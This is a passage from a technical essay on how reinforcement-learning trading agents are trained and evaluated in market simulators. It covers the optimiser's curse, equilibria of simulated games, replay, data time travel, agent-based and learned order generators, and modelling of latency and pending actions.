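The three-cell corridor from the first section shows the difference. There are four combinations of a starting cell (L or M) and a step (left or right). In the simulator whose steps were too reliable, the error was 0.2 for three combinations and 0 for the step into the wall, an average of 0.15. In the simulator with the false passage, the error was 0.8 for one combination and 0 for the others, an average of 0.2. The averages are similar, but the first simulator overstated the trained policy's score by 0.043 and the second by 0.976.

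*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the simulation lemma that replaces the largest error with the average error over the states and actions the policy encounters in the simulator. This average can differ greatly from the average error on recorded data. If a simulator is wrong only about orders above 500 shares, and these make up 0.01% of the records, its average error on the records is at most 0.0001. For a policy that sends such an order at every other step, the average error could be 0.5.

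*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) measures this with a coverage constant κ, the largest factor by which the relative frequency of any action in any state can be higher under a policy being considered than in the records. Here κ is at least 0.5/0.0001 = 5,000, and a guarantee based on the average recorded error becomes 5,000 times weaker. If the records contain no such orders, κ is infinite and there is no guarantee.

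Dann and colleagues also tested how well policies transferred from learned simulators, with standard physics programs standing in for the real world. Policies trained in an ordinary simulator, fitted to predict its data as well as possible, failed in three of four control tasks. Policies trained in a simulator built to correct exploitable errors came close to the best possible score in all four. The two simulators differed in both their data and their fitting method, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more. In a separate test on a pendulum, the new method raised the average prediction error from 0.055 to 0.076, but in the regions where the motion is hardest to predict, it cut the error from 0.178 to 0.081.

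### The optimiser's curse

Training tests many policies and keeps those with high scores, so it tends to keep policies that the simulator scores too high. This happens even if the simulator's errors are as likely to lower a policy's score as to raise it. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper about business decisions.

Suppose N policies have the same true value, and the simulator's errors are independent and normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ. The simulator then overrates the highest-scoring policy, on average, by the expected maximum of N such errors.

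| Policies compared | Average overrating of the apparent best |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5σ |
| 100 | 2.5σ |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ |

If every policy really earns nothing and σ is $100 a day, the best of 1,000 will appear to earn about $320 a day.

The policies don't need to be equally good for this to happen. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen policy's score is at least as high as the truly best policy's score. The best policy's score equals its true value on average, and that value is at least as high as the chosen policy's true value. So, on average, the chosen policy's score is at least as high as its true value.

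Larger differences between policies reduce the overrating, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. They compared three options whose true values were a fixed distance apart. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raises the overrating from 0.22σ to 0.54σ at a distance of σ, and from 0.05σ to 0.21σ at a distance of 2σ. The overrating at a distance of σ is that large even though the best option is chosen 73% of the time.

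The curse is also weaker when policies are similar, because their scores tend to have similar errors. The scores of a thousand small variations on one trading strategy contain far fewer than a thousand independent errors. An error that changes every policy's score by the same amount, such as a missing fixed fee, does not affect which policy is chosen.

Bugs can make the problem much worse than the table suggests, because their effects rarely follow a normal distribution. Suppose a simulator scores 1,000 equally good policies, 999 of them correctly, and overrates the other by 100 points. The standard deviation of the errors is 3.2 points, so going by the table, we would expect the policy with the highest score to be overrated by about 10 points. But a search for the highest score will always pick the overrated policy, whose score is 100 points too high.

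Running more simulated episodes averages out random noise, but not an error in the simulator's rules, which recurs in every episode. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) describes how noise builds up when several equally good models compete. Each new round of scores raises the leader's total by an average amount called the selection premium. If two models are tied and each gains or loses one point at random, the premium is half a point, but it is zero if one of them is already two points ahead. Over many rounds, the leader's advantage per round shrinks towards zero.

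Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same reasoning to robots. They train a policy on n simulators with randomly chosen physical properties such as mass and friction. They define the simulation optimisation bias as the average best score on the n simulators minus the best score achievable over all possible ones. The bias can't be negative and doesn't increase as n grows. Their argument assumes the real robot comes from the same range of possibilities as the simulators, so it doesn't cover a mistake that all the simulators share.

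Smith and Winkler proposed treating each score as a noisy measurement and moving it towards the average profit expected beforehand. If true profits vary between policies as much as the errors do, and both are normally distributed, the best estimate is halfway between the score and that average. Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities this requires would come from. This is a serious objection for a simulator, because records of ordinary trading give little indication of how large the errors become once an agent starts looking for them.

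### When other agents respond to the policy

The simulation lemma assumes that the live system has one transition function, whatever policy the agent uses. As the first section explained, this fails when the other agents are learning too. If they adapt to the agent, the live transition function depends on the agent's policy π, so we can write it as T_π. The simulator's error has two sources, and by the triangle inequality the total is at most their sum:

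error against T_π ≤ (error against the old market) + (difference between the old market and T_π).

If the simulator's error against the old market is 0.001, Lobel and Parr's bound is 9.0. If rivals then adapt to the new agent and shift 2% of the probability of the next state, the total error can reach 0.021, and the bound rises to 67.5. Nearly all of the increase comes from a change that happened after the developer collected the data, so fitting the simulator more closely to that data would hardly reduce it.

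A developer can instead consider a set of possible transition functions and judge each policy by its worst score across the set. When several agents each do this, the model is called a robust Markov game. In the earlier example of a dealer who might raise the price after a purchase of more than 500 shares, the worst cost is $200,400 for four small purchases and $203,200 for two large ones, so the small purchases are better by this measure. But this works only if the developer thought to include the price rise in the set. Dann and colleagues similarly object that robust methods often need a known set of possible errors, which is not available for a learned simulator.

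### Equilibria of a simulated game

Another approach is to treat the competitors as players who choose their own strategies, and to look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a δ-equilibrium, no player can gain more than δ by doing so.

Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, prove that if every payoff in one game is within ε of the corresponding payoff in another, each equilibrium of the first game is a 2ε-equilibrium of the second. With a simulated game and a true one, the proof compares what a player gets by switching strategy with what the player gets by staying:

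true payoff from switching
≤ simulated payoff from switching + ε
≤ simulated payoff from staying + ε
≤ true payoff from staying + 2ε.

The middle step holds because the player can't do better in the simulated game by switching strategies. Training rarely finds an exact equilibrium, but *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (2022) also covers approximate ones. If a player could still gain δ by switching in the simulated game, it could gain at most 2ε + δ by switching in the true game.

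In a game with many steps, ε may be large. If a simulated exchange has an error of 0.001 at each step and γ is 0.99, the payoffs can be wrong by 9.0. A player at a simulated equilibrium might then gain up to 18.0 out of 100 by switching strategies in the live market.

The condition also covers every player and every combination of strategies, including combinations nobody has recorded. Ten players with five strategies each have 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues estimate payoffs by running a simulator repeatedly, and note that their simplest statistical method becomes impractical as games grow. For payoffs between 0 and 1, that method would need about 110,000 runs per combination to estimate all payoffs to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, or roughly a trillion runs in total. Their guarantee covers only the simulator's average payoffs, so the difference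 between simulated and live payoffs would still have to be added to ε.

A 2ε-equilibrium may also be a poor prediction of what live players will do, since small changes in payoffs can create or remove equilibria. Suppose an agent earns 50 if a rival ignores its orders, loses 20 if the rival races it to the same trades, and earns nothing if it doesn't trade. In the simulator, the rival gets 10.1 for ignoring the agent and 10.0 for racing it. In the live market these two payoffs are swapped, so ε is 0.1. The simulated game has an equilibrium in which the agent trades and the rival ignores it. In the live market, the rival can gain at most 0.2 by switching, as the theorem guarantees. It switches to gain 0.1, and the agent's payoff falls by 70.

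## Choosing how the simulator responds to the agent

When an agent sends an order to a simulated exchange, the exchange's rules determine which waiting orders it trades with, but not what the other traders do next. A simulator can get the other traders' later orders in four main ways. It can replay recorded orders, jump to a similar moment in the records (data time travel), run programs that act as traders (agent-based simulation), or use a neural network that has learned from records to produce new orders (a learned generator).

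| Design | Data needed | Speed | Response to the agent | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Recorded orders | Very fast, up to millions of messages a second | Recorded orders arrive unchanged | Other traders never react |
| Data time travel | Recorded orders with many similar moments | Fast once the records have an index | Whatever followed a similar order in the past | The past moment differs in ways the match ignores |
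| Agent-based simulator | Few records, but many assumptions about traders | Slow, often thousands of messages a second | Programmed traders follow their rules | Wrong rules or the wrong mix of traders |
| Learned generator | A large set of recorded orders | One or more network runs per event | Whatever the network predicts | Poor predictions after unfamiliar orders |

Replay may be good enough for an agent whose orders are so small and rare that other traders would hardly notice them. An agent that quotes prices all day or trades large amounts needs simulated traders who respond to it. Interactive realism is how closely their response matches the live market's. It needs its own tests, because a simulator's prices can be very realistic until an agent starts trading and unrealistic afterward.

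### Replay

The crudest replays fill the agent's order at the recorded midprice, which ignores the spread. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) describes a more careful version with three programs: an exchange, a program that sends it the recorded orders at their original times, and the strategy under test. The sending program first rebuilds the opening order book, then replays the remaining events (86,615 for one hour in the paper's data). If the strategy buys more shares than are on offer at the best ask, it pays the next price up for the rest. The strategy therefore pays for its immediate market impact, but the recorded traders don't respond to its orders.

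The simulator can either insert the agent's order before the next recorded event and leave the rest of the record unchanged, or replace that event with the agent's order.

Suppose 20 shares are on offer at $100 and 50 at $101. The next recorded event is a purchase of 20 shares, and then someone offers 30 more at $100. The agent also wants to buy 20 shares.

- With insertion, the agent gets its shares at $100 and the recorded buyer pays $101. The simulator assumes that this buyer would still have bought at the higher price, and that the seller would still have offered 30 shares at $100 after two purchases instead of one.
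- With replacement, the agent's purchase is identical to the one it replaces, so the seller's response fits exactly. But if the agent had sold 20 shares instead, the simulator would have removed a purchase, added a sale and kept a response to the purchase.

*Consistent time travel for realistic interactions with historical data* recommends both methods only for systems that react weakly to a single event. Researchers studying market making usually choose insertion, which in that setting means assuming that the agent's orders don't affect what others do.

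JaxMARL-HFT, Mohl and colleagues' multi-agent simulator, uses insertion. At each step, it turns the agents' choices into orders, cancels most of their unfilled orders from the previous step, and shuffles the new orders at random. It places the cancellations and new orders ahead of the next batch of recorded messages, sends them all to a simulated exchange, and calculates the rewards. Because the recorded traders need no computation, thousands of copies of the simulator can run in parallel on one graphics processor. With two agents and 100 recorded messages per step, JaxMARL-HFT completed 21,969 steps a second, or about 2.2 million recorded messages. With ten learning agents of each of two types, training was 200 to 240 times faster than with a version running on ordinary processors.

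Mohl and colleagues trained a market maker and an execution agent together on a year of Amazon stock orders, about 400 million. The execution agent, which had to buy or sell 600 shares, saved up to 0.2 ticks on average (a tick is the smallest price step) compared with spreading the orders evenly over time. The market maker did better than a standard formula for setting quotes, but it still lost about 0.2 ticks on average and mostly chose not to trade.

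Part of that loss may come from the simulator. Cancelling an order at every step sends the market maker to the back of the queue, and Mohl and colleagues suspect this makes it harder to profit. The error could lead a developer to reject a policy that would have worked.

### Data time travel

Data time travel looks for a moment when the recorded traders did what the agent has just done, and continues from there. Let Xₜ be the state of the order book before event t, αₜ the recorded event and F the exchange's rules, so that the next recorded state is Xₜ₊₁ = F(Xₜ, αₜ). The agent's event α* leads to a different state, X* = F(Xₜ, α*). The simulator looks for another time t′ that satisfies two conditions:

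Xₜ′ = Xₜ and Xₜ′₊₁ = X*.

The book at recorded time t′ must match the current book, and the next recorded event must change it as the agent's action did. Training then continues from t′ + 1, using the recorded orders of traders who had actually seen such a change.

Two order books are almost never identical, so Ragel and Challet match only a few features. They describe the book by its spread and by whether more shares are waiting at the best bid or the best ask. They describe an event by whether it adds or removes shares, on which side, and at the best or second-best price. They ignore the number of shares. The simulator then works as follows:

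1. It lists the changes the agent needs to make, such as cancelling an old bid and placing a new one after the best bid has moved.
2. It searches the same day for moments with the same description of the book, after which recorded traders made the same changes within 20 events, in any order.
3. It discards moments very close to the current one, chooses one of the others at random and continues from the point where the changes are complete.
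4. If it finds none, it accepts a spread that differs by less than €0.30, preferring the smallest difference.
5. If it still finds none, it doesn't jump. It moves forward in the record by as many events as the agent caused.

Most of the agent's actions require a jump. To keep the search fast, the simulator prepares lists of the times at which each description and each type of change occurs, then looks for times that appear in all the relevant lists.

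Ragel and Challet tested this on Total, the most traded share on the Paris exchange, using records from 5 to 8 January 2016. Their market maker could place its bid and its ask at the best or second-best price, or sell off its whole position. It learned by Q-learning, which stores an estimate of the long-term reward for each action in each state and updates it after every reward. They trained 48 agents per day with each method, then tested every agent with both methods. The table gives the average gain per update.

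| Trained with | Tested with | Gain on the training day | Gain on other days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps | Jumps | 18.6 | 13.2 |
| Sequential replay | Jumps | 12.5 | 11.7 |
| Sequential replay | Sequential replay | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| Jumps | Sequential replay | 6.2 | 6.1 |

Ragel and Challet conclude from these gains that ordinary replay makes market making look harder than it is. The results on other days support only the narrower conclusion that the two methods produce different markets. In each kind of test, the agents trained with the method used in that test did better by 1.5. These results don't show which method is closer to the real market, and the agents were not tested live.

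Most of the higher gain came from changing the test rather than the training. Agents trained on sequential replay earned 7.6 in sequential tests and 11.7 in tests with jumps, which accounts for 4.1 points of the 5.6-point increase from 7.6 to 13.2. The higher gain is an improvement only if the market with jumps is more accurate than sequential replay. Ragel and Challet interpret the drop from 18.6 to 13.2 on new days as a sign that the jumps contain more information, but it could mean that the agents learned patterns specific to one day.

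The match is also very coarse. It leaves out recent buying and selling, although order flow has a long memory, and it treats an order for 100 shares like one for 10,000. A tolerance of €0.30 in the spread is wide for such a heavily traded share. The simulator also divides each trade among orders in proportion to their volume at that price, so a new order doesn't wait behind older ones. This probably inflates the gains from both methods.

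Jumps could create false profits in another way. Suppose the agent places a bid, and the simulator jumps to a moment in the record when a large buyer had just placed one. The large buyer's next orders then push the price up. Other traders' reactions to the bid could also occur in the live market, since they can't see who sent it, but the agent's bid would not cause the large buyer's later orders. This error could be substantial, because most of the short-term persistence in order flow comes from traders splitting large orders into smaller ones. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this error from that of other traders' reactions.

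### Agent-based simulators

An agent-based simulator produces reactions to the agent by running a program for each of the other traders. Byrd, Hybinette and Balch (2019), in *ABIDES*, describe an open-source simulator that can run tens of thousands of them. The exchange is also an agent, and all agents communicate only through messages modelled on those of the Nasdaq exchange. A central program called the kernel keeps the messages in a queue and repeats four steps:

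1. It takes the message with the earliest delivery time and moves the clock to that time.
2. If the recipient is still busy, it puts the message back in the queue until the recipient is free.
3. Otherwise it delivers the message, and the recipient may send messages of its own or ask the kernel to wake it later.
4. It marks the recipient as busy for as long as its calculations take.

When a learning agent buys every share at the best ask, the exchange fills the order and the best ask rises. Another trader that later wakes and requests the current prices receives the higher ask and may decide to sell. Its order also changes the book, so one purchase can eventually affect the whole market. The kernel can also add a different network delay for each agent, which matters for the timing problems in the next section.

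Researchers can measure these effects in ABIDES by simulating the same day twice, with and without the agent's order, which is impossible in a live market. ABIDES gives each trader its own sequence of random numbers, so the other traders change their behaviour only because the market around them has changed. If all the traders drew from one sequence, an extra draw by the learning agent would change the numbers the others received afterwards.

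*ABIDES-Gym* (2021) connects ABIDES to the interface that most reinforcement-learning software uses. An agent is active only when it receives a message, so the simulator doesn't have to keep checking idle traders. Running all the traders' programs still takes time. In Mohl and colleagues' speed test, ABIDES-Gym completed 734 steps a second on 64 processor cores, with about 100 orders per step.

The developer also has to decide which traders to include. Calibration usually means choosing their types, numbers and settings so that the simulated market has the same statistical properties as the real one. *Learning to simulate realistic limit order book markets from data* (Coletta, Moulin and colleagues, 2022) tested a mix from earlier research: 5,000 noise traders (who act at random), 100 value traders (who trade towards an estimate of what the share is worth), 25 momentum traders (who follow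 recent price changes) and one market maker. In the real market, a large price change tends to follow another large one, and this relationship weakens as the time between them grows, but in the simulated market it grew stronger.

Records don't name the traders or describe their strategies, and different populations can produce the same statistics. For example, suppose that value traders remove a fraction k of the gap x between a share's price and its true value at each step, while noise traders add random changes with variance σ²:

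x(next) = (1 − k) × x + noise.

The variance of the gap settles at σ²/(1 − (1 − k)²). It is 1 if k is 0.5 and σ² is 0.75, and also if k is 0.1 and σ² is 0.19. A developer who matches only the variance can't choose between these two settings, even though the simulator responds to an agent very differently under each. If an agent's purchase raises the price by $1, 3 cents of the rise remain after five steps when k is 0.5, and 59 cents remain when k is 0.1. The correlation between successive gaps would distinguish the two. A simulator with thousands of traders has many more settings, so matching a few statistics can still leave its response to an agent largely undetermined.

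A simulator can rely less on invented traders by combining them with recorded orders. *Multi-Agent Market Simulation for Deep Reinforcement Learning with High-Frequency Historical Order Streams* (Byrd, 2025) introduces minABIDES, which feeds a full day's recorded orders into the exchange alongside programmed and learning agents. The simulator has fewer than 1,000 lines of code and processes about 5,000 messages a second. The programmed agents react to the learning agent, but the recorded orders arrive regardless of what it does.

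Byrd tested a deep reinforcement-learning agent on one day in 2019, training it early in the day and testing it later. Across 480 runs without other programmed traders, it made an average of $0.42 per test period, with a standard deviation of $394. Byrd trained it again on five dates in 2024. It made average profits of $0.23 to $30.60 on four of them and lost an average of $67.58 on the other. If each date counts equally, the overall result is a loss of about $3.70. The results show that the software works, but they are too variable to establish that the agent learned a profitable strategy.

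### Background traders trained on data

A developer can also train the background traders instead of writing their rules. Zhang and Yu (2026) did this in *An Interactive Simulation Framework by Ensemble Imitation Learning Agents*, using minute-by-minute prices of QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 share index. They split the data from 2019 to 2024 into periods at major highs and lows. Within each period, they labeled every minute "buy", "sell" or "hold", depending on whether the price later rose or fell by a large amount. They then trained ten neural networks to imitate these labels, each on a different period.

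Another network, the action synthesis network, gives each of the ten traders a weight and predicts the next price change from their actions. Zhang and Yu trained it to reproduce historical prices. Then they added a reinforcement-learning agent to the simulated market, trained the agent there, and tested it on 12 unseen stretches of recorded prices. In the table, maximum drawdown is the largest fall from a peak.

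| Strategy | Average return | Average maximum drawdown | Return in rising markets | Return in falling markets | Return in sideways markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trained in the simulator | 1.98% | 4.97% | 12.24% | −6.63% | 0.32% |
| Agent trained on recorded prices | 0.97% | 9.11% | 18.64% | −14.19% | −1.55% |
| Buying and holding the fund | 0.96% | 9.11% | 18.64% | −14.19% | −1.56% |

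The agent trained on recorded prices did almost exactly as well as buying and holding, so comparing the agent trained in the simulator with it amounts to a comparison with staying fully invested. Keeping half the money in cash would also have reduced the risk, and would have returned roughly 9.3% in rising markets, −7.1% in falling ones and −0.8% in sideways ones. The agent trained in the simulator beat all three returns, but holding fewer shares could explain much of its smaller drawdown.

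The tests can't show whether the simulator responds correctly to trades, because they use recorded prices, which don't respond to trades. It may not, because the ten traders choose their actions from past prices and volumes. The action synthesis network could therefore reproduce history by using those actions to forecast the price, even if none of them would have moved it. A new agent's order might then have the wrong effect, or hardly any. The simulator also has no order book, which Zhang and Yu name as the next thing to add.

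### Learned generators

In most learned generators, one network stands in for all the other traders. The network produces an order, a simulated exchange processes it, and the updated market becomes part of the input for the next order. An agent's orders go to the same exchange, so they affect the orders the network produces afterwards.

Coletta, Moulin and colleagues trained such a "world agent" as a conditional generative adversarial network. This consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator G receives a description y of the market and some random numbers z, and produces an order. The description includes the spread, the volumes near the best prices, recent price changes and the recent balance of buying and selling. The discriminator D receives an order x together with y, and estimates the probability that the order came from the records. In the basic version, the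 training objective is

min over G, max over D: E[log D(x|y)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z|y)|y))].

The first average is over recorded orders and the second over generated ones. If D gives recorded orders a probability of 0.9 and generated orders 0.1, the total is −0.21. If it can't tell them apart and gives both 0.5, the total falls to −1.39. Training D raises the total, while training G lowers it by making the generated orders harder to recognise. Coletta, Moulin and colleagues used a more stable variant in which D gives each order a realism score instead of a probability.

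A generator that trains only on recorded markets can fail when it has to continue from its own output. One slightly odd order leads to an order book unlike those in the training data, which makes the next order worse. Coletta, Moulin and colleagues therefore ran the generator for several steps during training, increased the number of steps as its output improved, and used the discriminator to evaluate the resulting markets as well as the orders.

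In one test of the simulator's response, an agent bought heavily for half an hour. When it bought 10% of the volume normally traded in that time, the price rose by about 0.5% on average and later returned to its usual level. When it bought 50%, the price rose by more than 1% and stayed high. Under the square-root law, buying five times as much should multiply the price impact by about 2.2, so the result is plausible. But the comparison was with general findings about markets, not with the effect of the same purchases in a live market.

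Next-message prediction is the other common method, and works much like a language model. The developer splits each order into tokens, such as its type, price, size and the time since the previous order. The network estimates the probability p of each token given the tokens before it, and training reduces the average of −log p over the recorded tokens. *What Do Foundation Models for Market Microstructure Learn?* (2026) trains on windows of 512 messages, or 2,049 tokens. Splitting each order into more tokens slows the simulator, because the network predicts one token at a time. *LOBERT* (2025) notes that earlier models used 22 or 24 tokens per message.

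Some of these models also use the state of the order book. *M3* (2026) puts a description of the book before the sequence of orders, and *TradeFM* (2026) sends each predicted trade to a simulated exchange and gives the updated market state back to the network. *Prospects of Imitating Trading Agents in the Stock Market* (2025) uses the same method to predict a single trader's next message instead of the whole market's.

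Because training minimises the average error over recorded orders, the network may respond badly to rare orders, which a learning agent could send constantly.

A network that predicts recorded orders well can also respond wrongly to a common order from the agent. Because traders split large orders, a network trained on anonymous records learns to predict more purchases after each one. When the agent buys once and stops, the network may still generate the rest of a large order that doesn't exist, and the agent can sell to these simulated buyers at a higher price. Predicting the records more accurately would not remove this error, because the records do contain the pattern. Nigmatulin and colleagues built a benchmark for the market impact that such generators produce, which belongs with the tests for exploits discussed later.

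A simulator with more realistic output doesn't necessarily respond better to the agent. *FlowLOB* (Wang, Bacalum and colleagues, 2026) trained a network on eight Hong Kong stocks to turn random noise into sequences of 32 order-book states. It needs ten network runs per sequence, while the diffusion models in the comparison usually needed far more for similar quality. With states 0.1 or 1 second apart, its prices and volumes were closest to the real ones in 30 of 32 comparisons with two learned generators and two simpler simulators. With states 10 seconds apart, a simulator with random traders matched real prices better.

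These comparisons didn't include an agent's orders. FlowLOB takes the preceding market data and a desired scenario, such as high volatility, and produces the whole sequence at once, so an agent's order couldn't affect the market until the next sequence. At 0.1-second intervals, that could be up to 3.2 seconds later. The network also produces states rather than orders, so a developer would need another model to decide when the agent's orders fill.

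### Training a generator on its response

*INTAGS* (Wei, Coletta and colleagues, 2023) trains a generator to respond to an agent as a target market does. The researchers run the same trading agent in the simulated and target markets, measure how the price changes after it buys, and adjust the generator to make the price changes more similar.

The measurement has to allow for the agent's choice of when to buy. Suppose the price rises by 2 cents a step half the time and is otherwise flat. Each purchase adds 1 cent, so the price rises by 3 cents after a purchase in a rising market and by 1 cent in a flat one. If the agent makes 80% of its purchases in rising markets, the average rise after a purchase is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 cents. If it bought equally often in both, the average would be 2 cents. Wei and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to purchases in situations where the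 agent seldom buys.

They then compare the results using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = E[k(f, f′)] − 2E[k(f, g)] + E[k(g, g′)].

Here f and f′ are measurements from separate runs of the simulator, and g and g′ are measurements from the target market. The function k is close to 1 for similar values and close to 0 for very different ones, so the MMD is zero when the two distributions are the same. Some operations in an order book, such as deleting an order, have no useful derivative, so the generator can't be trained in the usual way for a network. Wei and colleagues instead treat it as a policy. They try several orders at each step, simulate the rest of the run five times for each, and raise the probability of orders that lead to a lower MMD.

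Comparing the price change after a purchase distinguished the two markets in about five runs, while comparing the agent's total reward took around 30. Wei and colleagues also found that the reward immediately after an action depended on the current order book and the exchange's rules, so it gave little information about how other traders respond. Similar profits in two markets are therefore weak evidence that the markets respond to the agent in the same way.

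Since they had no suitable real trading data, Wei and colleagues used a market simulated in ABIDES as the target, with 5,000 noise traders, 100 value traders, 25 momentum traders and two market makers. Training took about two hours on a machine with 96 processors. The new generator came closer to the target's total volume at the ten best prices than an adversarial network trained in the ordinary way, and its buy and sell volumes were better balanced. It still got the size of the spread wrong, and neither generator reproduced how long orders waited before they began to fill. When they instead trained the new generator on the price change since the start of the run, the number of completed trades improved but the volumes in the book became less realistic.

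The experiment shows that one simulator can learn to respond more like another. To use INTAGS for a live market, a developer would need records of the agent's own live trading. Price changes with other causes would hide much of the market's response to the agent, so the developer might need far more runs than the 100 that Wei and colleagues used from ABIDES. The records would also lack the market's responses to orders that only a new policy would send.

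## Reproducing delay and asynchronous action

A simulator can correctly predict what competitors will do and still overstate a policy's score if it gets the timing of their actions wrong. Most reinforcement-learning software gets this timing wrong by default because it pauses the simulated world while the agent chooses an action.

### What the usual loop hides

In the usual loop, the simulator gives the agent an observation, waits for an action, applies it immediately and returns the next observation. With several agents, it waits until all of them have chosen, then applies their actions together. *SIMWORLD* (Ren, Zhuang et al., 2025) describes a city simulator whose synchronous mode uses this loop, which suits experiments that need exact timing and repetition. In its asynchronous mode, each agent runs at its own pace, and every 0.1 seconds the simulator processes whatever actions have arrived.

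Waiting for the agents makes training simple and repeatable, but it changes the problem in several ways:

- The agent always acts on current information.
- Computation takes no simulated time, so a slow policy has no disadvantage.
- A fast agent may have no advantage in a race. With the random shuffling of orders in JaxMARL-HFT, for example, it wins no more often than a slow one.
- Every action takes exactly one step, even if some take much longer in the live system.

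### Three parts of latency

The delay between an event and the effect of an agent's response has three parts: the time before the agent learns of the event (inbound delay), the time it takes to choose an action (processing delay), and the time before the action takes effect (outbound delay). *Fast Agent-Based Simulation Framework of Limit Order Books* (Belcak, Calliess and Zohren, 2020) combines all three into one number, the time from when the exchange produces a piece of information to when it processes the resulting order, including any wait in the exchange's queue.

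Suppose that the three delays are 4, 5 and 1 milliseconds (ms), a total of 10 ms, and that the best quotes change 20 times a second at random. If λ is the number of changes per second and d is the delay in seconds, the chance that the quotes have changed before the order takes effect is

1 − e^(−λd).

This is 1 − e^(−0.2) ≈ 18% for a 10 ms delay and 1 − e^(−1) ≈ 63% for a 50 ms delay.

Ignoring the delay can lead a developer to choose the wrong policy. In an invented example, an order fills only if the quotes haven't changed. A small neural network needs 2 ms in total to respond and earns $1.00 on each order that fills. A large network picks better trades and earns $1.20 per filled order, but needs 50 ms.

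| Policy | Total delay | Profit per order with the clock paused ($) | Profit per order live ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 2 ms | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Large network | 50 ms | 1.20 | 0.44 |

The simulator ranks the large network higher, although it earns less than half as much in the live market. A developer who compares networks of different sizes in such a simulator will tend to choose one that is too slow.

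The total delay determines how old the information is when the order takes effect, but the simulator must model inbound delay, computing time and outbound delay separately. The agent can read new data and send a cancellation while an order is travelling to the exchange, but it may be unable to do either while it is computing. Inbound delay also applies to reports of the agent's own trades, so its record of how many shares it holds may be out of date for a few milliseconds.

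### Fixed-step and event-driven clocks

A fixed-step clock moves simulated time forward in equal intervals and treats everything within an interval as simultaneous. This suits driving and other physical systems, where positions change continuously, but it is a poor fit for an exchange. The traders in the London races described earlier were often only 5 to 10 microseconds apart. Separating them with 5-microsecond steps would take 720 million steps for an hour of trading, most of them empty.

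An event-driven clock, like the one in ABIDES, jumps directly to the next message. ABIDES records time in nanoseconds, and Byrd and colleagues calculate when each message arrives as

arrival time = sender's current time + computing time + any requested delay + network latency + random variation.

A developer can set the network latency for each pair of agents to simulate one trader's computer being next to the exchange and another's being in a distant city. A trader with a slow policy sends its orders later, and also less often because it stays busy while it computes.

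An event-driven clock doesn't count an agent's computing time unless the developer adds it. In the simulator of Belcak and colleagues, simulated time freezes while agents process their messages, however long they take, so an agent can send an order with no delay unless its programmer specifies one. Network delays can be missing too, since the latency model in ABIDES is optional, as *ABIDES-Gym* notes. The developer has to time the policy on the computer that will run it live, preferably under a realistic load, and enter the result as the agent's delay.

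The other traders need realistic delays too. Belcak and colleagues filled a simulated exchange with traders who place orders at random, and varied the delay between when the traders saw market information and when the exchange processed their orders. The variance of the spread changed with the delay in a resonance-like pattern, and the delay markedly changed how a large trade affected the order book. These traders had no strategies to adapt, so the changes came from timing alone.

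Byrd and colleagues suggest moving one trader further and further from the exchange, without changing its strategy, and recording its profit at each distance. This experiment would also help a developer whose delay measurements are uncertain. If a policy's profit disappears when the delay rises from 10 to 12 ms, the developer can't rely on a measurement that might be wrong by 5 ms.

### Adding pending actions to the state

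Delay also makes the agent's decision harder, because its observations no longer determine what happens next. Suppose an agent is trying to sell all of its 100 shares, and each order takes effect after three steps. It sends an order to sell 100 shares at step 1. At steps 2 and 3 it still observes a holding of 100, so a policy based only on the holding will send the same order twice more. By step 6 the agent has sold 300 shares and owes 200.

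The remedy is to include the pending actions in the state. If sₜ is the current state and aₜ the action chosen at step t, the new state for a delay of three steps is

xₜ = (sₜ, aₜ₋₃, aₜ₋₂, aₜ₋₁).

The oldest action, aₜ₋₃, takes effect and helps determine the next state. The other two queued actions move forward one place, and the agent's new action joins the end of the queue. In the example, the agent sees at step 2 that it has already ordered a sale of 100 shares, so it can wait. *CALF* (Purves and Liò, 2026) credits this method to Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht, who showed that it turns a problem with a fixed delay back into an ordinary Markov decision process. The same method handles late observations if the agent keeps a list of the actions it has taken since the last observation.

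This greatly increases the number of states. With 15 possible actions and a delay of three steps, each state becomes 15³ = 3,375 states, because any of the 15 actions could be in each of the three places. A problem with 1,000 states grows to about 3.4 million. If the delay is ten steps, each original state becomes about 577 billion. Purves and Liò cite a proof by Walsh and colleagues that no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth in the worst case.

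A neural network doesn't store a separate value for every state, so three pending actions add only a few inputs, but it still has to learn how the combinations of those actions differ. Finer time steps make this harder, since a 150 ms delay leaves three actions pending with 50 ms steps and 15 with 10 ms steps.

When delays vary, the agent doesn't know which of its pending actions have already taken effect. The best policy may then depend on the whole history of observations and actions. In practice, developers give the network several recent observations, or use a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the past from one step to the next. An exchange reduces the uncertainty by confirming each order it accepts or fills, although the confirmations also arrive late.

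Adding pending actions solves only part of the problem in a competitive system, because other traders also have orders on the way to the exchange. An event-driven simulator keeps all of these orders in its message queue, but a live agent can see only its own. A policy with access to the whole queue could therefore trade on orders that would be hidden from it in a live market.

### Fixed, random and measured delays

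The simplest delay model applies the same delay to every message. A random model draws a new delay for each message from a distribution, and a model based on measurements replays delays recorded on the real connection. The choice of model matters when delays grow just when the agent is most active.

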